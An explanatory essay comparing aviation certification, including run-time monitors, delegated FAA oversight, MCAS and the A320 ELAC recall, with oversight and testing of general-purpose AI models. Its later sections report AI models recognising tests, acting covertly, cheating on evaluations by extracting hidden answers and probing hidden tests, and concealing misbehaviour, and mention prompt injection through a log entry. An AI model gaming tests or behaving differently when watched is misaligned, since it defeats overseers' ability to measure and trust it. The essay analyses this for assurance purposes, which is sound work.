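When engineers can't list a network's errors before a flight, they can try to catch them as they happen. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the network's output or its effect on the aircraft. If the monitor detects danger, a switch disconnects the network and a simpler backup takes over. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering for critical missions, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001.

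ASTM, a standards organisation, published the first standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. ASTM developed the standard for unmanned aircraft but thinks parts of it may also suit crewed aircraft.

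ASTM includes a monitor, a switch, a backup and an input manager that checks the data the other three use. Each of the four must have enough assurance evidence of its own. The system is protected only when the monitor can detect the danger and the backup can handle it.

The switch must also happen early enough. Suppose an airplane is descending towards flat ground at 100 feet per second. The backup takes one second to respond, then pulls up with an acceleration of 64 feet per second every second. Before it levels off, the airplane loses

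100 × 1 + 100² ÷ (2 × 64) ≈ 178 feet.

A monitor that switches at 300 feet leaves a margin, but switching at 150 feet is too late, even if the monitor and backup both work perfectly. The input manager also matters, because if the height came from the altimeter that reads 600 feet too high in such a descent, the airplane would hit the ground before the measured height fell to 300 feet.

Military aircraft already have a system that works this way, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which Brat and Pai (2023) describe in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report. It warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and flies the recovery itself if the pilot does not respond. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto-GCAS contains no neural network and that the unassured function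 it monitors is the human pilot. The example supports using a simple monitor on something too complex to verify, provided the monitor can recognise the danger from trusted measurements.

### One missed error in 10,000

Suppose that a network controlling an aircraft gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours on average, and that the result would be a hazardous failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The largest share of these errors that the monitor may miss is

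10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or one in 10,000. The backup must be about as reliable, because the errors that the monitor catches still end in a hazardous failure if the backup then fails.

The monitor and backup also have to share the limit. If *m* is the share of errors that the monitor misses, *b* is the chance that the backup fails after taking over, and *f* is the number of false alarms per hour, the total rate of hazardous failures is approximately

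10⁻³ × m + (10⁻³ + f) × b.

With no false alarms, the system just meets its limit if *m* and *b* are both one in 20,000.

Testing the monitor on the network's natural errors takes as long as testing the whole system directly against the 10⁻⁷ limit. To support a miss rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 independent errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 hours, the network would take about 30 million hours to produce that many.

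A simple monitor saves work because engineers can check it in ways they can't check a network. They can deliberately introduce thousands of errors, if they know what realistic errors look like. They can also write down the monitor's rule, such as "switch if the height falls below 300 feet while the airplane is descending at 100 feet per second", trace it to the code and test each condition. All the premises of the ordinary software argument can therefore hold for the monitor, even though most of them fail for the network.

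Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor's assurance level match the severity of the worst effect it guards against, which for a hazardous failure condition would normally mean Level B. This reduces the risk of programming mistakes in the monitor but does not alone establish the miss rate, because a correct program can still miss a danger if its sensor is inaccurate or its threshold is wrong.

The miss rate must also hold in the situations where the network fails. Suppose that half the network's errors occur in snow, and that snow also affects the monitor's sensor, so that the monitor misses one in ten of those errors. The monitor then misses at least 5% of all errors, and hazardous failures occur about 500 times as often as the limit allows. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that whatever makes the network fail should not also disable the monitor. The FAA demands the same independence of display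 monitors.

They also want evidence that the backup is safe from any state in which it might take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a way to relax this requirement. The backup keeps proposing escape paths, and the monitor accepts a path only after checking that the aircraft can fly it safely. If the backup fails to find a new one, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. The backup could then be a neural network, because safety depends on the monitor's check. That check requires a trustworthy model of how the aircraft moves and where the obstacles are.

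Run-time assurance still requires evidence about the main network, as Brat and Pai stress. If the network in the example were wrong once in ten hours instead of once in 1,000, the monitor would have to catch all but one in a million of its errors.

### Where a monitor for a camera gets its answer

Auto-GCAS can detect that an airplane is about to hit the ground without information about what the pilot intended. A monitor for a runway detector has a harder task because it needs its own information about where the runway is to detect errors in the network's estimate of that position.

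| Source of information | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about plausible answers | The runway jumps sideways between two images | The network mistakes a taxiway for the runway throughout the approach |
| GPS and a database of runways | The network chooses a taxiway 150 metres from the runway | An error smaller than the uncertainty in the GPS position |
| A second network | A mistake peculiar to the first network | A mistake in conditions missing from both sets of training data |
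| A detector of unfamiliar images | A mistake in weather absent from the training data | A mistake on an image that looks familiar |

GPS is the most independent source in the table, because low sun and snow on the runway don't affect it as they affect a camera. It can also be less accurate than the network, as long as it is accurate enough to catch dangerous errors. But the visual landing system that Daedalean tested was meant as a backup to GPS, so if GPS failed, the crew would depend on the network without a working monitor.

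GPS receivers have a comparable monitor. Brat and Pai describe receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which compares the signals from different satellites and raises an alert if they are inconsistent. It works because a receiver can usually pick up more satellites than it needs to calculate its position. A runway detector with one camera and no other source has no extra signals to compare.

A monitor can detect unfamiliar images without knowing the right answer, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that many of these detectors are themselves built with machine learning. The monitor is supposed to have more assurance than the network it checks, so using a second learned system brings back the problem the monitor was meant to solve. The paper adds that any software that prepares data for the monitor needs the same level of assurance as the monitor.

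A network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether its output is correct. *GURU* cites evidence that a network's uncertainty estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data. In snow, a runway detector might report 99% confidence in a wrong answer, and a monitor that relied on this figure would accept it.

A network's failure to report an object is particularly hard to detect. If a camera system misses a small airplane ahead, its output looks the same as it would for an empty sky. A radio signal from the other airplane could reveal the mistake, but a camera is most useful for finding airplanes that do not send one.

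Run-time assurance is therefore much stronger evidence for a network that flies the aircraft within limits that trusted sensors can check than for one that is the aircraft's only source of information about its surroundings. A partial monitor can still help a perception network, but the applicant may claim credit only for the errors they can show the monitor catches.

### False alarms at bad moments

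A more sensitive monitor misses fewer errors but interrupts the network more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example raises a false alarm once every ten hours. The backup then takes over about 100 times as often, so its chance of failure has to fall from one in 20,000 to about one in two million for the system to stay within its limit.

About 100 of every 101 alarms would also be false. ASTM warns that false alarms undermine users' confidence in the system, and a pilot who has seen dozens of them may override the real one. Auto-GCAS reduces the problem by waiting until after a human pilot would have acted. This works because the airplane can still recover at that point. A less agile aircraft would have to start its recovery sooner, so its system could not wait as long.

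The harm from a false alarm depends on when it happens. Stopping is a reasonable backup on a taxiway, but if the monitor stops an airplane while it crosses a runway, another airplane may be about to land there. Climbing is usually a good backup during an approach, though less so with a failed engine and high ground ahead. The safety assessment must therefore treat an unnecessary handover as a separate failure condition and classify it for each phase of flight.

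Handing control to a pilot also takes time. If a network is steering an airplane along the runway at 120 knots and the pilot takes three seconds to understand the situation and respond, the airplane travels about 185 metres in that time and could drift off the side. An applicant that names the pilot as the backup needs evidence that pilots can take over in the time available, such as results from simulator trials in which the handover comes without warning.

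### Where run-time assurance stands

In 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* called run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. Ancel et al. (2024) report NASA's flight tests of this approach on small drones. A system that ran independently of the unassured autopilot assessed risks and could respond automatically or through the pilot.

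AVSI, an aerospace industry research body, has listed as an open question whether such monitors can work for all machine-learning applications, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they cannot.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026, concludes that machine learning still needs significant advances in safety assurance and certification before it can be used safely and effectively in critical systems. The project behind it ran from 2021 to 2024 and assessed run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how an aircraft should respond when something goes wrong). The report recommends new standards written for AI and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people interact with AI.

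## Independent findings and the control of changes

An applicant that relies on a run-time monitor must justify the monitor's threshold, sensors and backup, and someone else must judge whether the justification is adequate. Aviation has three levels of independent checking. The first is a check by another engineer in the same company, as in DO-178C's independence requirements. That engineer uses the same documents as the developer and faces the same deadline. The second is a check by a separate organisation, such as an outside test laboratory, which has its own managers and habits, but the developer usually pays it and chooses what to show it. The third is a check by the authority, which has no product to sell and is the only one of the three that can refuse to find compliance.

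An independent reviewer also needs to know what there is to review, because even an FAA engineer with no stake in an airplane can't object to a feature that nobody has described to her.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA lets some manufacturers do certification work on its behalf through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company, although the unit's members are Boeing employees.

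The case for delegation is partly practical. Certifying an airliner involves more drawings, analyses and test reports than the FAA's engineers could examine, and the manufacturer's specialists often understand a system better than anyone else. If those specialists handle routine findings, the FAA can concentrate on new and dangerous features.

The FAA gave a similar reason in July 2026, when it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. The certificate is the last approval each airplane needs after production. The FAA had taken over this task for the MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks issuing the certificates. The FAA reports that both found comparable production quality over eight months.

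The comparison was sensible because a lenient Boeing unit would probably have reported fewer problems in its own weeks. But Boeing's staff knew about the arrangement and may have been more careful than usual. The results also concern only whether each airplane matches the approved design, so they are not evidence that Boeing's staff would object to a dangerous design.

The case against delegation is that these employees judge their own employer's product. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities, examined the approval of the 737 MAX. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found "undue pressures" on members of Boeing's ODA unit. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, Boeing effectively audited its own design.

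### How MCAS grew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the 737. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's type certificate. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they produced extra lift that made the control column too easy to pull back. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

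Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if the angle of attack and the load on the airplane were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed a handling problem at low speed too, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

After these changes, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off MCAS. If a pilot used the trim switches on the control column to bring the stabilizer back and then released them, MCAS could act again five seconds later. The FAA (2021) put the single sensor and the repeated commands at the top of its list of safety issues.

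In October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. A false angle-of-attack reading also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### A hazard classification that relied on pilots

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as a major failure condition. It assumed pilots would recognise within a few seconds that the stabilizer was moving by itself, pull back on the column, and use the trim or cutout switches. It did not think they needed to know about MCAS to do this, and the pilots' manual did not describe the system.

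The classification determined how much evidence the design needed. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A design that depends on this sensor alone just meets the limit for a major failure condition, but the same rate is 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. The rule against single failures would also prohibit the design in the catastrophic case, even if the sensor were far more reliable.

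The assumed reaction time mattered because MCAS moved the stabilizer by about 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who responded after three seconds would have to correct 0.8 degrees of movement, while one who took ten seconds would have to correct the full 2.5 degrees. In a 2012 simulator session, before Boeing raised the limit on this movement, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler reports that the House committee's final report blamed faulty assumptions about pilot response times, among other causes.

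Boeing had tested the assumption in simulators, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, not the false sensor reading that would cause it. On the accident flights, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots who did well in the simulator had only one problem to diagnose, so their success was weak evidence that a crew could find the same problem among several alarms.

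None of this required a mistake in the MCAS code. The software would pass a requirements-based test that sent it a high angle of attack, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and checked that it commanded the nose down. It would also command the nose down on a false reading, because the requirements did not include a comparison with the sensor on the other side of the aircraft. It could do this even with every trace link complete and every line of code covered by tests. The danger came from the requirement to act on one sensor and from the safety assessment that allowed it.

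### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposals for certifying MCAS. According to AIN, the panel blamed the agency's "limited involvement" and its inadequate awareness of what the system did. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that too few FAA specialists worked on the new design. Reuters reported that the panel also found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

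The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had grown, but that key certification engineers did not. The engineers who most needed to reconsider whether "major" was still the right classification therefore lacked the information that would have prompted them to do so.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". More FAA engineers would have helped only if Boeing had told them about the changes and they had examined MCAS as a whole.

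### The reforms and the MAX-7

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve individual members of ODA units, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical features. The law also penalises managers who interfere with ODA members' work. These measures address the problems investigators found, but they still depend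 on the manufacturer recognising what is critical and disclosing it.

The act also required new airliners approved after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew. The two MAX versions still awaiting approval, the MAX-7 and the MAX-10, would have missed that deadline. Congress exempted them on condition that the MAX fleet get an additional check on angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning.

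The FAA approved the MAX-7, the shortest version, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. According to the FAA (2026), its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. Before approval, the agency required updates to the flight-control software and alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The existing anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. MAX airplanes already in service had the same fault, and the FAA had limited their use of the system in 2023.

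This account comes from the FAA, and it cannot show that the agency would catch another problem like MCAS. It does suggest that the FAA now does more of the critical work itself. The agency also withheld approval until Boeing had changed the design.

### Approval covers one configuration

When the FAA approves a design, it approves a specific set of parts and software versions, called a configuration. A company that changes any of them has to show that the design still complies. The company classifies the change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as strength, reliability or handling. All other changes are major and need closer attention from the FAA.

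Software developers use a change-impact analysis to decide which existing evidence still applies after a change. They follow the trace links from the change to the requirements, code and tests it affects. They also look for indirect effects. A new function may use up memory or processor time, or send data between parts of the program that used to be separate. It may also change how the crew uses the system, or undermine an assumption in the safety assessment.

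The invented altitude display, for example, has to show the backup altitude within 0.1 seconds of detecting that the main data is bad. It checks its sensors every 0.05 seconds and needs another 0.03 seconds to redraw the screen, so it takes 0.08 seconds at most. The developers then add a climb-rate display, which slows the program so that it checks only every 0.08 seconds. The backup altitude can now take 0.11 seconds to appear. The developers have not changed the routine that selects the sensor, but its old test results no longer show that the display meets its requirement.

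The same analysis applies to MCAS. After the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, engineers needed to ask whether pilots could still recover in the assumed time, even if few lines of code had changed.

Airlines may also distrust an update. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that many bugs had led US airlines to avoid updating the MAX's flight management software. An airline that keeps the old version knows that software's faults better, but goes without any corrections in the new one.

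### The A320 software that Airbus withdrew

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigators. The airplane lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes NTSB records.

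Attention turned to the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. The suspect software version, L104, was part of a programme to improve safety, which Airbus (2023) had described as a way to bring its older fly-by-wire families up to the technology of newer ones such as the A350.

Airbus told airlines on 28 November to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day. The published figures for the number of airplanes measure different things:

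| Airplanes | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially affected worldwide | About 6,000 | Airbus |
| Still waiting for the modification on 1 December | Fewer than 100 | Airbus |
| US-registered airplanes that the FAA's order covered | 2,007 | FAA |
| US-registered airplanes that might need the modification | About 550 | FAA |

The worldwide figures are from Airbus (2025), and the US figures are from the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The FAA's order included airplanes that needed no work because it also prohibited owners from changing them into an affected configuration. For each airplane that needed work, the FAA estimated three hours of labour, or $255.

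The cause is less certain than many accounts suggest. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus limited the problem to one type of ELAC hardware running L104 and said that earlier versions of the software were not affected. EASA has been more cautious. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, lists a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's record likewise describes the software's design only as a possible factor.

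Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, checked the radiation data and found that the days before the incident had been abnormally quiet. This is good evidence against a solar storm, but it doesn't rule out radiation. Cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time, and a single particle can flip one bit of data in a computer. Flipping the first bit of 00000101, which is 5 in binary, changes the number to 10000101, or 133.

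A software update can make the same hardware more vulnerable to flipped bits. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners mainly rely on several channels doing the same calculation, so that the good ones can outvote a corrupted one. Programmers can also store critical values in triplicate, as he did for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and whose data had too little protection, but he calls this a guess. If he is right, tests that flipped bits in L103+ would have given no evidence about the new function.

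The FAA acted before anyone had established the cause. It needed only to determine that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop on other airplanes of the same design. One incident with a plausible cause and a catastrophic worst case was enough for the agency to reconsider whether the design was safe.

Configuration records made the response quick. A mechanic could identify L104 by its part number, which ended in 118, and replace it with the version ending in 117. Airbus also limited its alert to particular combinations of software and airframe. The alert covered every airplane with L104 and the newer engines, but covered those with older engines only if they had certain wingtips or a function that reduces the load on the wings.

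### Who checks AI developers

In the United States, no authority approves a general-purpose AI model before its release. Developers, the White House and the state of Illinois have introduced or promised weaker checks.

Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. The developer chooses the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. Even if one of its teams reviews another's work, that review is no more independent than a check by a second engineer at the same company. Outsiders can read the system card but usually can't examine the full results.

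In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. The evaluators could see unreleased models and internal test results that a system card leaves out. Unlike the Boeing employees in the company's ODA unit, who exercise the government's authority, the evaluators would be outsiders with no government authority. They could block a release only if the AI company gave them that power, and the company would also control their access.

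Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require an independent audit. Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers of the most capable models must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028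 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, writes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer pays the auditor, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, notes that the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must also keep an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns, which could indirectly help the auditor, since employees may know about undocumented problems.

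DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as one of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. The audit's main limitation is that an auditor can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework allows too much risk. Similarly, MCAS met its requirements, but the requirements themselves were unsafe.

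| Check | Who sees the evidence | Who can refuse approval | What happens after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | The applicant, its ODA unit and the authority | The authority | The applicant must show that the changed design complies |
| System card | The developer; the public sees a summary | Only the developer | The developer decides what to retest |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders, as far as the company allows | The developer, unless it gives them a veto | They can examine the new version if the company lets them |
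| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | Only the developer | No legally enforceable duty to recheck |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | Nobody outside the company; the attorney general can seek penalties | New disclosures for some changes, and an audit once a year |

The Illinois law generally follows California's, which requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk in these reports and state how far outside evaluators took part. But much can change between audits. Suppose an auditor finishes in January, and the developer retrains the model in March and lets it run programs on users' computers in April. The April change may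 create new ways to cause harm even if the model's weights stay the same. An aircraft maker would have to work out which earlier evidence still applied before putting either change into service. The Illinois auditor might not examine the changes until the following January.

Illinois officials will learn about some failures sooner. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a software distributor, the law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An incident report could alert Illinois officials to a dangerous update, much as the JetBlue flight alerted EASA and the FAA, but the Illinois officials would have no approval to withdraw.

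## Whether general-purpose AI models can meet such a standard

A regulator who could refuse to approve an AI model would first have to decide what its developer must show. In aviation, that depends on the system's intended function. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text and offer for almost any task people can put into words.

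### Four questions for a chatbot

The FAA's circular on displays has four questions for checking whether an applicant has described a function well enough. The table gives answers for a general assistant and for a hypothetical airline tool, built on the same model, that summarises maintenance records.

| Question | General assistant | Maintenance tool |
|---|---|---|
| What is its intended function? | To help with questions and tasks | To list every defect that recurs within 90 days in one airplane's log, with a reference to each entry |
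| What will people decide on the basis of its output? | Anything from a recipe to a dose of medicine | Whether to order an extra inspection |
| What other information will they use? | Unknown, and possibly none | The log itself and the fixed inspection schedule |
| Where and by whom will it be used? | Anywhere, by anyone | In one airline's planning office, by trained planners |

The assistant's developer could replace its answers with a long list of popular uses, but the list would only describe past use, and users would not have to keep to it.

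The airline's answers are specific enough for an engineer to define a failure. The tool could report a defect that never recurred, or leave out one that did. A planner who opens the log entries will notice an invented defect, so that mistake wastes a few minutes. An omission is more dangerous because a summary with one defect missing still looks complete. Such a summary is misleading information, like a believable but wrong altitude. The airline can set a limit on omissions and test the tool on old logs in which specialists have marked every recurring defect.

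The model keeps its other abilities even when the airline uses it for a narrow purpose. It could still follow an instruction hidden in a log entry (prompt injection). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of behaviour that appears only when testers imitate real use. The airline therefore needs ordinary software around the model, for instance to reject any output except a list of entry numbers and to prevent the model from changing a record. Engineers can check that software by the usual methods.

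The airline must also know which model it is using. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. After such an update, the airline would have test results for a model it no longer uses.

### The premises of the argument

To apply aviation's standard of evidence to an AI model, a developer would need five premises to hold:

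1. The model has a stated function.
2. It works within a bounded domain.
3. The developer can list the ways it might fail and rank them by severity.
4. Its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use.
5. The tests measure what they are meant to measure.

The maintenance tool has a stated function, and the general assistant does not. The tool's domain is also easier to define. A domain can be bounded even if it contains a vast number of inputs, as long as developers can describe the conditions that matter. For a runway detector, these include distance, weather and light. For the maintenance tool, they might be the type of aircraft, the length of the log and the abbreviations mechanics use. Nobody has a comparable list for a general assistant. According to Lee and colleagues, a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with the way someone prompts it or with fine-tuning, which is further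 training on a smaller set of examples. Developers can make the assistant refuse certain subjects, but they then need a system that recognises those subjects in any language and under any disguise, and that system is usually another trained network.

Safety engineers can go through an airplane's functions and ask what happens if each one stops or goes wrong. It is hard to list a general-purpose AI assistant's failures in the same way, because the severity of an error depends on what the user does next. A misplaced decimal point may only ruin a recipe, but in a drug dose it may kill a patient.

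AI researchers have mostly started from the worst outcomes instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite an influential definition of catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal is a hazard only once the likely damage passes that threshold, and who decides. A developer that looks only for catastrophes can also overlook lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

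Ranking failures also requires a unit for counting them. A developer cannot adopt aviation's limits without accounting for exposure, meaning the total number of flight hours or conversations. If an assistant handled a billion conversations a day and caused one death per billion conversations, it would cause 365 deaths a year. That rate resembles aviation's strictest limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but a fleet of 1,000 airplanes at that limit would expect one catastrophe in about 333 years.

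The usual way of calculating risk, by combining probability and severity, does not work for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if the severity of human extinction counts as infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. British safety regulation can avoid this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a company to stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But the company needs some estimate of the improvement to apply the rule.

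### Models that recognise a test

An altimeter in a pressure chamber behaves as it would in flight at the same pressure, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in use because the wording of a task can reveal that it is a test.

Researchers can sometimes see this happen because many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, or signs that the model believed it was in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common.

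A worst case gives an idea of how far this could distort a result. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of

10% × (1 − a).

The measured rate is 9.8% when *a* is 2%, and 7.9% when *a* is 20.6%. The model would seem to have improved by about a fifth without behaving any better in service. For the measured rate to fall to 1%, the model would have to recognise 90% of the tests.

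A test-awareness rate of 20.6% would cause a moderate error if the model always wrote down its suspicions, but that is not a safe assumption. The model may also recognise some tests more easily than others, and a scenario that offers an easy chance to deceive its developers could look especially contrived.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since training might only have taught that model to avoid detection.

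A deceptive model that recognised a test for deception might pass it, as an honest model would, so a pass would be little evidence of honesty. This is a serious problem for a standard based on tests. METR thinks evaluators cannot resolve it through traditional testing before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The maintenance tool is easier to test, because the airline can run it on last year's logs, which have the same format as today's. Developers of a general assistant can also replay recorded requests, with the users' permission. That helps with common tasks, but there may be few or no recordings of the rare situations in which a model could do the most damage.

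### When the measuring instrument is at fault

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. It gives the model software tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was difficult to estimate because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others it included code in its early submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

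The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

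Counting cheating as failure is a strict way to measure how much useful work a model can do within the rules. It is lenient when the test is meant to check whether the model is too weak to be dangerous, because a model that found the answer key might have been able to solve the task honestly, and a score of zero hides that ability. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

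Faulty tasks can also make a test score misleading. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in one coding benchmark were broken. A broken task can reject correct programs or accept incorrect ones. Suppose a model scores 65% on such a benchmark. If all the broken tasks rejected the model's programs, it solved 65 ÷ 70, or 93%, of the sound tasks, but if they all accepted its programs, it solved only 35 ÷ 70, or 50%. Running the model more times would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

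Aircraft engineers would check the gauge before accepting the result of a pressure test. AI testers can check their tests in a similar way, by having people solve the tasks and by reading the records of what the model did. OpenAI and METR found these faults by looking for them, and a developer who reported only the final scores would have missed them.

### One safety case, worked through

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer has to supply this reasoning, which DO-178C mostly leaves out. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

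Many AI researchers build these cases from claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as facts that people can trust, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company wants to offer a model on its website and is worried that someone untrained could use it to break into a water company's control system. Its case might look like this:

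- **Claim:** Offering the model on the website does not enable an untrained person to break into a water company's control system.
  - **Argument:** A break-in takes skills that an untrained person lacks. If the model lacks them too, it cannot enable the break-in.
    - **Sub-claim:** The test tasks cover the necessary skills.
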